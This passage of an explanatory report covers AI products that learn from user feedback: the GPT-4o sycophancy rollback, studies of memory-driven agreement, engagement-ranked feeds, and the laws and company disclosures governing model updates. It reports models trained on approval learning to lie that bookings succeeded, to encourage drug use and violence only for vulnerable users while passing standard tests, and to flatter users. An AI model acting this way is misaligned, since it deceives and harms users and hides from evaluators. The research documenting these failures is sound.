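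OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with users would do well on both these tests and the new reward. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy.

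Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to these vague impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

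The thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy, but the size of its effect is unknown. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it gave a broader explanation, saying that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called all this an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model with one change left out, which would be needed to measure how much each change contributed.

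OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an "alpha" testing phase for volunteers and fuller release notes, since it hadn't announced this update in advance. In its first account, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of default personalities. One of those personalities, Nerdy, later caused ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

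### Training for approval

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of the problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that encouragement.

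In the experiment with the most worrying result, Williams and colleagues made 2% of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. Background information described these users as gullible or dependent. The model learned to recognise them and gave harmful answers only to them. This makes the failure hard to spot from outside. If 2% of conversations are affected, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

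Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

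Language models simulated the users, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting. The study shows what training on approval can produce if a few users reward harmful answers, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens in products.

Later evidence from real products shows milder problems. Meta's experiment with heart reactions produced more cheerful, less helpful answers and many goodbyes, and Han and colleagues concluded that the score should be used only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of Meta's production chatbots, reports similar problems with models that predict a thumbs-up. Users often rate the final answer but not the clarifying questions before it, so the predictor scores long answers above questions, the opposite of the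 flaw in Composer's reward. People also tend to give ratings, like hearts, at the end of a chat.

Meta's developers therefore stopped using these predictors as a direct reward and now use them as one of several scores for ranking sample answers. This limits how much the model can exploit any quirk in the predictors. It is probably the most practical documented remedy, but the model also learns less from users.

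*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people prefer to be agreed with, using three collections of people's choices between answers. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
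| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it is harmless, because it is good to agree with someone who is right. But the large gap in the last column comes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters most resemble the users of a real product. The overall gap in the Chatbot Arena data was 16.3 points on high-stakes claims, about twice the gap on low-stakes ones. A company that replaces paid annotators with its own users may therefore get worse data.

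A weak preference can also produce a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this in terms of β, the pressure that training puts on the model to seek reward (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). When training maximises reward with a penalty for straying from the original model, the standard solution is

new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ),

where the odds compare a flattering answer with a candid one and Δ is the difference in their rewards. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time, odds of 0.25, and flattery earns just 0.2 more. With β = 1 the rate rises to 23%. With β = 5 it reaches 40%, and with β = 10 it reaches 65%, though the preference in the data is the same each time.

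Flattery can also come from training that involves no users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some instructions rewarded validating the user's views or avoiding corrections. After 1,000 steps of training on such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite quality. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to cause trouble. For 20 random ones, inappropriate agreement rose in some cases and fell in others. Still, a new version that flatters more than the last one isn't by itself evidence that the company trained it on users' ratings.

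### Memory and flattery

Memory can make an assistant more agreeable without any training. Suppose a user writes that she is taking leftover antibiotics for a cold, and the assistant explains that they don't work against viruses. If the memory system saves only "treats colds with antibiotics", then when she asks about a sore throat a month later, the model has her mistaken belief in its context but not the correction.

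*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, the researchers generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked the model the question, giving it the conversation in one of several forms, and counted how often a model that had been right without context switched to the user's wrong answer. With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions. With only the notes that a commercial memory service, Mem0, had made from the conversation, it switched on 41.2%. With notes from two other services, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The rates were far lower on science and medicine, at 1.1% with the full conversation and at most 3.7% with notes.

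The user's history is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the product condenses and presents it. Further tests suggested that a cause was the loss of the assistant's side of the conversation. When the simulated assistant pushed back instead of supporting the user, switching with Mem0 hardly changed (43.7% and 42.1%). When the user then admitted the mistake, switching fell to 6.9%.

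Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, and checked with a separate test that the system could still recall facts.

| Version of memory | Switched to the user's view, moral questions | Same, science and medicine | Correct on recall test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 as sold | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
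| Summaries of the conversation instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, but the test version couldn't revise old ones, so they would probably start to contradict each other over the months. When the input included the assistant's replies, the system often recorded the assistant's corrections as part of what the user believed.

Other studies find effects in the same direction, but the sizes differ enormously, mostly because the studies chose their cases differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the (synthetic) user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and 32,000 tokens of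 unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone can't explain the result. The profile's effect shrank to 3.9 points when those 32,000 tokens came between the profile and the message.

Jain, Park and colleagues asked models for advice about ten situations in which an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, with and without context from 38 people's real chats. Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 33 points, from 36%, and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16 points, from 73%, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Adding the raw conversations instead raised the first three models' rates by only 2 to 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain much of the difference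 between the two.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rate, a median of 97.8% across 18 models. Its software searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a model failed a case if any one of three attempts went wrong. The figure therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, not that memory spoils 98% of answers. GPT-5.2 did better than most, failing 59% of the cases.

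Deleting false memories wouldn't solve the problem, because accurate ones can also lead to wrong answers. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a memory that pointed to a wrong answer cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 56.1% to 40.2%, the largest drop among three models. In *Memadapter* (2026), accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% with memories that were accurate and relevant, and every answer that went from right to wrong followed the memory. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 25 questions on each of three benchmarks, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

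*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that once an agent has rewritten a user's mistaken claim as guidance for itself, it applies the claim to other subjects too. People other than the user can also corrupt an agent's stored memories.

The 7-point average is the most useful of these figures for an estimate because it covers many models and has good controls. But it comes from a stress test that used messages chosen to invite agreement, unlike most questions people ask an assistant. The newest models in the two broader studies were among the least affected, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did badly on the moral questions with Mem0. Bensal and colleagues tested memory services that developers buy separately, so it remains unclear whether the memory systems inside ChatGPT or Claude lose corrections in the same way.

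More agreeable answers don't necessarily change what people do. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose assistant remembered earlier sessions accepted no more of its impossible suggestions in a final task than the control group did. They may have accepted slightly more of its plausible ones (0.17 standard deviations), but that result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The trial was also short and would have missed small effects.

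### Feeds that rank by engagement

Recommenders have the same weakness on a larger scale, because people may click on posts that make them angry. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised. Field experiments on real platforms have found smaller and less consistent effects.

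In experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, researchers working with Meta restored the chronological feed for some users, reduced reshared posts for others and showed others fewer like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarization or other political attitudes, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their views. Neither switch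 changed polarization or party identification.

The explanation seems to be that the ranked feed changed whom people follow. It promoted conservative posts, and 11.7% of users newly switched to it followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off. A test that only switches a recommender off can therefore miss effects the recommender has already had, which is a problem for any estimate based on turning off a product's learning.

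The result calls for caution because it comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the less popular chronological feed, and from the algorithm as it was in 2023. The experiment also compared two whole feeds, and X's engineers decide what their system rewards, so it can't distinguish between what the algorithm had learned from users and what X had built into it.

Researchers have tested changing the ranking more directly than any other remedy. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's feeds on X. Stray and colleagues report that, after ten days, the gap between users' feelings towards their own party and the other one had narrowed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-point scale. They then ran a much longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit, from before the 2024 US election until February 2025. Five alternative rankings promoted material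 such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news.

Taken together, the five narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees, which would offset two and a half years of its recent growth in the United States. The effect on the study's full index of polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence didn't change, and users reported slightly fewer good experiences. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people still saw the usual feeds on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might see a larger effect.

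### What users catch that tests miss

Companies should still listen to users, because their feedback can reveal problems that tests miss. GPT-4o passed OpenAI's fixed tests and its A/B tests, and the problem became clear only after two days of wide use, from signals that included users' feedback. OpenAI concluded that its tests can't predict every problem and that real use helps it find the subtle ones. The models trained by Williams and colleagues also passed standard tests while lying about bookings. Their simulated users never found out, but a real customer who arrived at the airport without a ticket would complain.

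In these cases, feedback alerted people to a problem. A single complaint can prompt someone to look for the cause, even if most users are content. A reward based on thumbs ratings combines everyone's reactions and changes the model without anyone asking why people reacted as they did. Most of the failures above came from using feedback as a reward, which needs different safeguards from using it to find problems.

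Ignoring what users have said does harm too. If someone has told her assistant about a nut allergy, suggesting a recipe with almonds is worse than flattering her a little. Bensal and colleagues found that when the simulated user had been right, stored notes corrected up to 87% of the model's wrong moral answers. Pulipaka and colleagues let the model see only memories that closely matched the question, and made the required match progressively stricter. At the strictest setting, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful memory properly rose from 20% to 97%.

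## What the law requires when a product keeps learning

A company can usually train a product on what its users do and release the result without first asking a regulator. Medical devices are the main exception so far. For other products, the duties depend mostly on what the product is for and whose data it learns from, so a video service can update its recommender's weights every ten minutes without telling anyone.

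### Learning systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has rules specifically for AI systems that keep learning. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the word "may", a system with frozen weights also counts as an AI system, and adaptiveness alone creates no legal duties.

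The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two groups of them. The first is systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. The second is products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check (Annex I). An ordinary chat assistant, code editor or video feed is in neither group.

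If a high-risk system continues to learn, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires companies to design it so that biased outputs don't distort the data it learns from later. Suppose a hiring system underrates applicants who have taken a career break. The employer then hires few of them, so the system gets few examples of such people doing well, and training on the employer's results keeps their ratings low. One remedy would be to interview a random sample of low-rated applicants and include the results in the training data. The same article requires protection, where appropriate, against people who tamper with training data, for example by using fake accounts to flood a product with ratings.

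A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For most purposes on the Act's list, the company carries out the assessment itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, it must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Schnurr explains is a change that the company didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

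When a system continues to learn, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the company described it in advance, assessed it and recorded it in the technical documentation. Suppose the maker of a hiring system plans monthly retraining and commits to keeping accuracy at 85% or more and the gap between men and women at three points or less. An update with 87% accuracy and a two-point gap is within the plan, but one with 90% accuracy and a five-point gap is outside it and would probably need a new assessment, despite its higher overall accuracy. These limits are invented, and the article doesn't set any figures.

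The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory note in the Act, describes the continued learning covered by the exemption as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Online learning clearly fits this description, and memory arguably does too, since an assistant that automatically saves notes changes how it responds. Retraining by staff every few months fits less well, but a company could still plan for it in the first assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes of any kind.

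This gives companies a reason to describe future changes broadly. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines how the burden of repeat assessments is divided among the companies that supply, modify and use the system. In his example, an employer retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It is unclear whether that is routine maintenance or a substantial modification, and the Commission was still preparing its guidance when he wrote in June 2026.

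Many small updates can together change a product a lot, as with the coding model described earlier that gradually became less likely to edit code. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, though he warns about the cost. He generally favours leaving routine updates alone, and he wrote the paper for a think tank project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

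Under Article 72, companies must also monitor high-risk systems after selling them. One purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

As of December 2026, companies don't yet have to follow the rule on feedback loops or the other requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management.

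| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties for listed purposes such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The amendments didn't postpone the articles on repeat assessments and monitoring after sale, but those articles have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The amendments also didn't change the exemption for planned learning.

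The Act also exempts high-risk systems launched before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate deadline applies to public authorities. The amended text doesn't specify whether new weights count as a significant change in design. Suppose a company launches a hiring system in November 2027 and lets it learn from employers' decisions for the next five years. If a regulator regards the learning as part of the original design, the system might never come under the duty on feedback loops, even if it ends up behaving very differently from the version that went on sale.

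### General-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They apply throughout a model's life, including to changes after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

However, further training by the original company doesn't legally create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says that such training is part of the same model's lifecycle whether it happens before or after release. If OpenAI trains an existing model further on users' chats, the result is legally the same model, no matter how much its behavior changes.

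A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold. It also describes cases in which training with far less computing power quickly changed what a model could do, which suggests that the threshold is a poor measure of changes in behaviour.

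Frequent updates make the one-third threshold even harder to apply. Suppose a coding company starts with somebody else's model and updates it every five hours, each time using 0.03% of the model's original training compute. Each update is far below the threshold, but if the updates count together, the total passes it after 1,112 updates, or about 232 days. The company's legal position would then depend on how a regulator counts the updates, even though the model might behave almost the same on day 233 as on day 231.

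Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have additional duties. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists continuous risk assessment and reporting of serious incidents among them. For large assistants, these two duties are the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to keep checking a model as it learns.

Every provider also has to publish a summary of its training data. In the Commission's July 2025 template, providers state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and, separately, whether they used data from their other services. A provider that keeps training a released model on new data has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A model with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through about 880 versions in six months, so an outsider can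 see from the summary that the model keeps learning but not how quickly.

The legal status of live tests is unclear. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions". For high-risk systems, the Act allows such tests with an approved plan and participants' informed consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, and says it is unclear whether an A/B test of an updated model inside an existing product counts as research or as a release. Cursor's training method depended on showing each checkpoint to real users, so this distinction would matter a lot for any high-risk product that learned the same way.

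The 2026 amendments put most of the big assistants under one supervisor, the Commission's AI Office. It now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, with exceptions that include regulated products. The office can order a company to give it access to a system and to keep data and documents. Keeping records could be especially useful when a product changes quickly, since the version that caused a complaint may be replaced within a day.

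### Medical devices and plans approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

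The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three documents:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example for software that reads chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the model to work with images from newer scanners |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Test on 2,000 images kept out of training, and release only if the model detects at least 92% of tumours |
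| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | More hospitals can use the software, but it might get worse on older scanners |

If the retrained model detects only 91% of tumours in the test, the maker can't release it under this plan. The maker also can't use the plan to add a new disease, because the FDA never reviewed that change and the device has to stay within its intended use.

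A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, whether to one hospital's copy or to every copy. Online learning in a medical device is therefore legally possible, but the maker has to specify its limits in advance. Those limits are much easier to specify for tumour detection, where later tests can confirm the diagnosis, than for a chat assistant that answers questions on any subject.

Counting these plans would overstate how many devices learn from use. A maker might get a plan approved and never carry out the changes, or retrain on images it bought from a hospital that doesn't use the device. The FDA's total of more than 1,200 authorised AI-enabled devices by mid-2025 is even less useful for an estimate, because it includes devices whose models stay fixed.

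The EU's planned-change exemption works on a similar principle, and its medical device rules already require makers to deal with significant software changes. Schnurr uses an invented case to show how a plan can still miss a risk. In it, a hospital uses one company's software to estimate how dangerous an operation will be for each patient. Another company's software uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards.

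The first company now retrains its model on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the model's estimates for elderly people improve. But the scores have a slightly different meaning after retraining. The alarm software, which nobody has changed, still interprets them the old way, so it may raise alarms too late for some patients. Each product complies with its own plan, so a regulator who reviews them separately could miss the problem.

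### Training on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whatever the product is for, so it covers much of the learning that the AI Act does not cover. A company needs a legal basis both to train on people's chats and to keep notes about them in a memory.

For training, companies often rely on "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. The company must have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that this basis can work for AI training, but it requires a case-by-case assessment. One factor is whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and giving them an easy way to object can help the company's case.

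An early test came in April 2025, when Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the EU and on their conversations with Meta AI. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the use of public posts. On 21 May Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, announced that Meta had improved its notices and objection form in response to the regulator's concerns. On 23 May the court refused the order, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, and Meta began training a few days later.

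The ruling came from urgent proceedings, so it didn't settle the question for every court. It also mainly concerned public posts. Someone who asks an assistant about a medical test result has a much stronger expectation of privacy, and health data has extra protection under the GDPR.

A person has a right to have her data erased in many circumstances. A company can delete a memory or a stored chat, but nobody can reliably remove what a model learned from one source. The company can leave her chats out of the next training run or block certain answers, but neither step changes the weights that people are using now.

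What the law requires depends partly on whether the model's weights contain personal data. The Board concludes in its opinion that they can. It treats a model as anonymous only if someone would be very unlikely to identify a user from it or extract her data by querying it. A model would easily meet that standard after learning a single correction to a date format, but not if it had memorised a phone number.

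The Board says regulators can order a company that trained on data unlawfully to delete the data or even the model. The US Federal Trade Commission used this remedy in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such an order would be very costly for a company that serves all its users with one large model. It might be costlier still with online learning, because each checkpoint builds on the earlier ones, so removing one week of unlawfully used data could mean repeating months of updates.

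### Recommenders and the Digital Services Act

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommenders use, why those criteria matter and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, a duty that has applied to the first platforms in this group since August 2023.

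A feed without profiling can still learn from users. For example, it might show everyone the videos that got the most clicks in the past hour. Its choices then change with what viewers do, even though it ignores each viewer's history. A researcher who switches off profiling therefore measures the effect of personalization, not the full effect of learning.

Very large platforms that operate in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. An ordinary weight update isn't a new feature, so a recommender can change thousands of times between assessments. Such a platform is much more likely to need an assessment before it replaces its whole recommender with one built on a language model, as YouTube and Kuaishou have done in parts of their services.

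Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, when an AI system is part of a very large platform, regulators are to start with the platform's Digital Services Act risk assessments and audits. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

Enforcement has only recently reached recommenders. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the grounds were its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its recommender. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the platform's switch to a recommender based on Grok. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommender and features such as infinite scrolling.

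Earlier, in October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop the apps from switching people back to the profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued Meta. The case shows why an option's existence is weak evidence of how many people use it.

### California and China

Two California laws, both in force since 1 January 2026, apply when a company substantially changes a model. The training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. They must do so again when they release an update, including one that results from retraining, that materially changes how the system works or performs. The summary must state when the developer collected the data and whether collection is continuing.

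The frontier-model law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards this total, so a model could pass the threshold after release. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and the largest developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company that releases a slightly changed model every few hours could argue that no single version is substantially modified, much as it could under the EU's rules.

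China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies must regularly review their algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations or delete the labels the system uses to describe them. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must register the algorithm within ten working days of launch and report changes to the registered details within the same period. The details include the type of algorithm and its field of use. Retraining usually doesn't change these details, so a company can retrain a registered recommender daily without registering it again.

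China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbot providers to get training data from lawful sources and to obtain consent when the use of personal information requires it. Security requirements issued in February 2024 ask providers to let users opt out of having their inputs used for training, through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. Draft rules for humanlike companions, released in December 2025, go further and would require separate consent before a company could train on users' conversations. Companies usually get far less data when users must opt in than when they can opt out, so such a rule could reduce how much a companion learns from its users, even if its memory keeps working as before.

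### Four products compared

The table shows how these laws apply to four kinds of product, assuming that each product operates in the places named and that nobody uses the first three for a high-risk purpose.

| Product | Does an update based on users' behaviour trigger a new duty? | Main duties in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot's memory | No | In the EU, have a legal basis for the notes and let people see, correct and delete them |
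| A coding model replaced every five hours | Rarely for one update; in California, yes if it materially changes the system | In the EU, meet the general-purpose model duties if the model qualifies; publish training-data summaries |
| A video recommender | No for new weights; in the EU, very large platforms must assess risky new features first | Explain the main criteria; very large platforms also offer a feed without profiling and assess risks yearly |
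| A diagnostic device | In the US, yes if the change is significant and no approved plan covers it | Follow the plan or make a new submission |

A chatbot can move into a stricter category without any change to its software. Schnurr describes a company that uses a general assistant to filter job applications. Once the high-risk rules apply, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the assistant's purpose. If the company leaves memory on and the assistant's notes about past hires influence later rankings, those notes could create the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 is meant to prevent.

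How the law applies is less clear if the company gives the assistant to all its staff and someone in the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs. The assistant's maker may not know about this, and the employer may never have decided to use AI in hiring. Whether the assistant's memory is part of a high-risk system could then change from day to day, depending on what one employee asks the assistant to do.

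## What companies disclose and what outsiders can check

Companies can legally withhold many details of how their products learn from users, so outsiders depend largely on voluntary disclosures. A full account would state which user signals the company trains on, how often the model's weights change, what tests each change must pass, how many users contribute data, and where to find a dated list of versions.

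### Five disclosures from six companies

The table compares what six companies have published in help pages, release notes, engineering posts and system cards (the reports that accompany new models). It includes Yandex as the recommender company because Yandex has described its music service in unusual detail. "None found" does not rule out disclosure, since a company may have published the detail somewhere obscure.

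| Company | Signals from users | How often weights change | Tests before a change | Number of users included | Version log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Chats, ratings and, with permission, saved memories (help pages) | Release dates only | Describes its usual release tests | None found | Dated release notes |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions that users allow, and rated chats (help pages) | Release dates only | System cards for major models | None found | Public change log |
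| Google | Chats, feedback and reviewers' suggested answers (privacy notice) | Release dates only | None found for updates that use chats | None found | Named releases |
| Meta | Interactions with AI features (privacy pages); hearts and thumbs (research papers) | Adds data on a rolling basis, but gives no schedule for models | A/B and safety tests of experimental versions | None found | None found for Meta AI |
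| Cursor | Accepted and rejected suggestions, kept edits, follow-up messages (engineering posts) | Tab: 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025; Composer: about 5 hours in early 2026 | Automated tests for Composer | Total Tab requests, but not the share it trained on | Named releases; none found for the checkpoints in between |
| Yandex | Plays, skips and likes (technical report) | Every ten minutes | None found for each update | None found | None found |

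Cursor and Yandex, which update fastest, have published the most about update speed, while the makers of the biggest assistants publish more about settings and releases. Engineering posts can go out of date without anyone correcting them, as Cursor's may have. None of the six companies appears to have published how many people's data went into a particular model, which is the most important number in the table for making an estimate.

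Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 provides the clearest link between users' chats and named assistant models. The card, quoted in the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists data from users who had opted in to training. Anthropic's help pages are less specific because they don't name the models. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini is vaguer. According to CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, it lists information from "our users or human trainers and researchers", so a reader can't tell how much came from customers and how much from people OpenAI paid.

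### The transparency index

Those two reports are part of a yearly comparison of AI companies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

Scores fell partly because the questions got harder. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so it is easier to compare different companies' 2025 scores than one company's scores from 2024 and 2025.

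| Indicator | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the main sources of usage data in training | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how users learn that it trains on their data | 0 | 1 |
| Explains how it labels, updates and retires versions | 1 | 1 |
| Publishes a change log | 1 | 1 |
| Publishes a policy on keeping and deleting data | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic's two scores for versions follow from a footnote. Wan and colleagues list only two indicators that OpenAI met and Anthropic didn't: a reward programme for reporting flaws and the data policy.

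OpenAI scored zero for telling users about training. It entered "Not disclosed" for that indicator, even though its evidence for the data policy included a help page about opting out of training. The score therefore reflects how fully a company filled in the form as well as what it had published. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

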